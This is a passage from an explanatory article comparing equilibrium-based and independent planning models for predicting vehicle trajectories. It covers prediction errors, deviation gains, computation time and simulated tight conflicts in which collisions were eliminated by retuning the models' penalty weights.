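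The much larger advantages over SMIRL and SUMO provide little evidence about anticipation. The equilibrium version beat SMIRL by 0.93 metres among interacting vehicles and 0.94 metres among the others, and it beat SUMO by more among the vehicles that were not interacting. Those gaps must come mainly from how the models describe a single driver.

All the models made large errors for reasons unrelated to anticipation. About 90% of the squared error in the equilibrium version lay along the vehicle's path, so the model usually predicted the route correctly but got the timing wrong. The recordings did not include the traffic lights, which probably explains some of the timing error. When Khakpour and colleagues gave the models each vehicle's endpoint, the differences between the three versions were no longer significant, and the cooperative version had the smallest error.

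The recorded traffic also involved little negotiation. Vehicles on crossing paths typically stayed 9 to 13 metres apart in the model's short-range forecasts. In a separate check on the 96 vehicles, removing all interactions from the model did not make its predictions significantly worse. A fixed forecast can do well in such traffic for the same reason constant-velocity forecasts did well on nuPlan.

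However, the test put fixed forecasts at a greater disadvantage than driving would, because each version predicted the whole drive from its first moment and could not observe the others again. Dai and colleagues' planner corrected its forecasts every 0.2 seconds. An independent planner that replanned as often might have lost less than 0.33 metres, but Khakpour and colleagues did not test one. They also did not test a level-2 version, so their results do not show how much of the gain a second round of response would capture.

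### Close in position, far in incentives

Khakpour and colleagues also calculated deviation gains, which Dai and colleagues had not done. For each vehicle, they searched for a lower-cost plan, starting from the current plan and from two altered copies of it, and expressed the reduction as a share of the vehicle's cost. The search finds only nearby improvements, so it could miss a better plan with the opposite passing order.

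In the equilibrium version, when the solver had converged, 93–94% of vehicles could lower their cost by no more than 1% by changing their plans once they knew what the others would do. In the independent version, only 58–60% were in this position, so about four in ten could have lowered their cost by more than 1%. The deviation gains were also 50 to 250 times larger in the independent version, but this ratio is less informative than the share of vehicles. A solver that looks for an equilibrium reduces the gain almost to zero (the median was below a millionth of the cost), so nearly any gain is large by comparison.

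Yet the two versions described where the cars went almost equally well. On the 819 vehicles used for fitting, the equilibrium version's paths were on average 1.00 metre from the recorded paths, and the independent version's were 1.03 metres away. Similar errors alone do not show that the two versions' paths were close together, since one could be too far ahead and the other too far behind. But because both errors were only about a metre, the paths were at most about two metres apart on average.

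The effect of a two-metre difference in a car's position depends on what is nearby. In this model, a driver following another car at 7 metres per second wants a gap of about 15 metres, and the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, so being four metres short carries four times the penalty of being two metres short. On an empty road, the same two metres would change nothing. Measuring incentives distinguishes these cases, because the driver would regret the plan only when the other car is near, whereas measuring position counts them equally.

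Fixed forecasts are likely to produce such regrets in a queue. Suppose the car in front has to slow down for the car ahead of it. The forecast still has it driving at its preferred speed, so the follower's plan leaves too short a gap. The follower would have done better to brake earlier. Its planned path differs only slightly from the path it actually takes, but the plan is a poor response to the other cars.

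The relevant measure depends on the model's purpose. For a traffic simulator that has to reproduce positions, it is accuracy, which falls by 4% with independent planning. For a car that has to carry out its plan, the deviation gain matters more, because it measures what the car gives up by following the plan. Neither measure shows whether the drivers were at equilibrium, because Khakpour and colleagues did not calculate how much the recorded drivers could have gained by deviating. They use equilibrium to resolve conflicts in a simulation and do not claim that drivers solve games.

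The time needed to compute an equilibrium rose quickly with the number of vehicles. The median was 0.4 seconds for one vehicle, 1.9 for two, 5.2 for three and 10.4 for four, so with four vehicles the solver took longer than the drive it was predicting. Over the 42 test cases, the equilibrium version took 6.4 seconds on average and the independent version 2.8. The independent version's time includes computing a plan for every vehicle in the scene, whereas a car on the road would need only its own.

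### Conflicts tighter than any in the recordings

A model fitted to drivers who keep their distance may fail when vehicles are forced close together. Khakpour and colleagues took 12 recorded pairs of vehicles on crossing or merging routes and created 93 tight conflicts by shifting one vehicle in time, so that the two would reach the same point within two seconds of each other. Both vehicles used the equilibrium version of the model, planning five seconds ahead and replanning every half second.

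With the weight for avoiding crossing traffic at 100, close to its fitted values, 43% of the conflicts ended in a collision. The planner was still searching for an equilibrium, but the game had the wrong utilities. The penalty for contact was capped, so when two cars were about to touch, braking could lower a car's utility more than the contact penalty would. A car could then hit another and still have no profitable deviation.

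Khakpour and colleagues could not have found the mistake from the recordings, because crossing vehicles stayed so far apart that the avoidance penalty was almost always close to zero, and changing its weight hardly moved the simulated paths. They therefore set this weight from a safety target. Raising it tenfold cut collisions to 12%. They also raised the weight on steering, to make turns as gentle as those of real drivers, and replaced the contact penalty with a much steeper one shaped like the outline of a car. With all three changes, none of the 93 conflicts ended in a collision or a deadlock.

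The two new weights also reduced the prediction error for ordinary traffic from 7.45 metres to 7.29, about half the improvement the model gained from having the vehicles anticipate each other fully. For a designer with limited time, better utilities may therefore be worth nearly as much as more rounds of response.

Khakpour and colleagues tested these conflicts only with the equilibrium version. If two cars arrive together, each using a forecast that the other will keep going regardless, they might both brake and then both set off again, or they might avoid each other more reliably than the equilibrium planners did at first. Recorded traffic contains too few of these encounters to show which would happen, and these are the encounters in which a fixed forecast differs most from an equilibrium.
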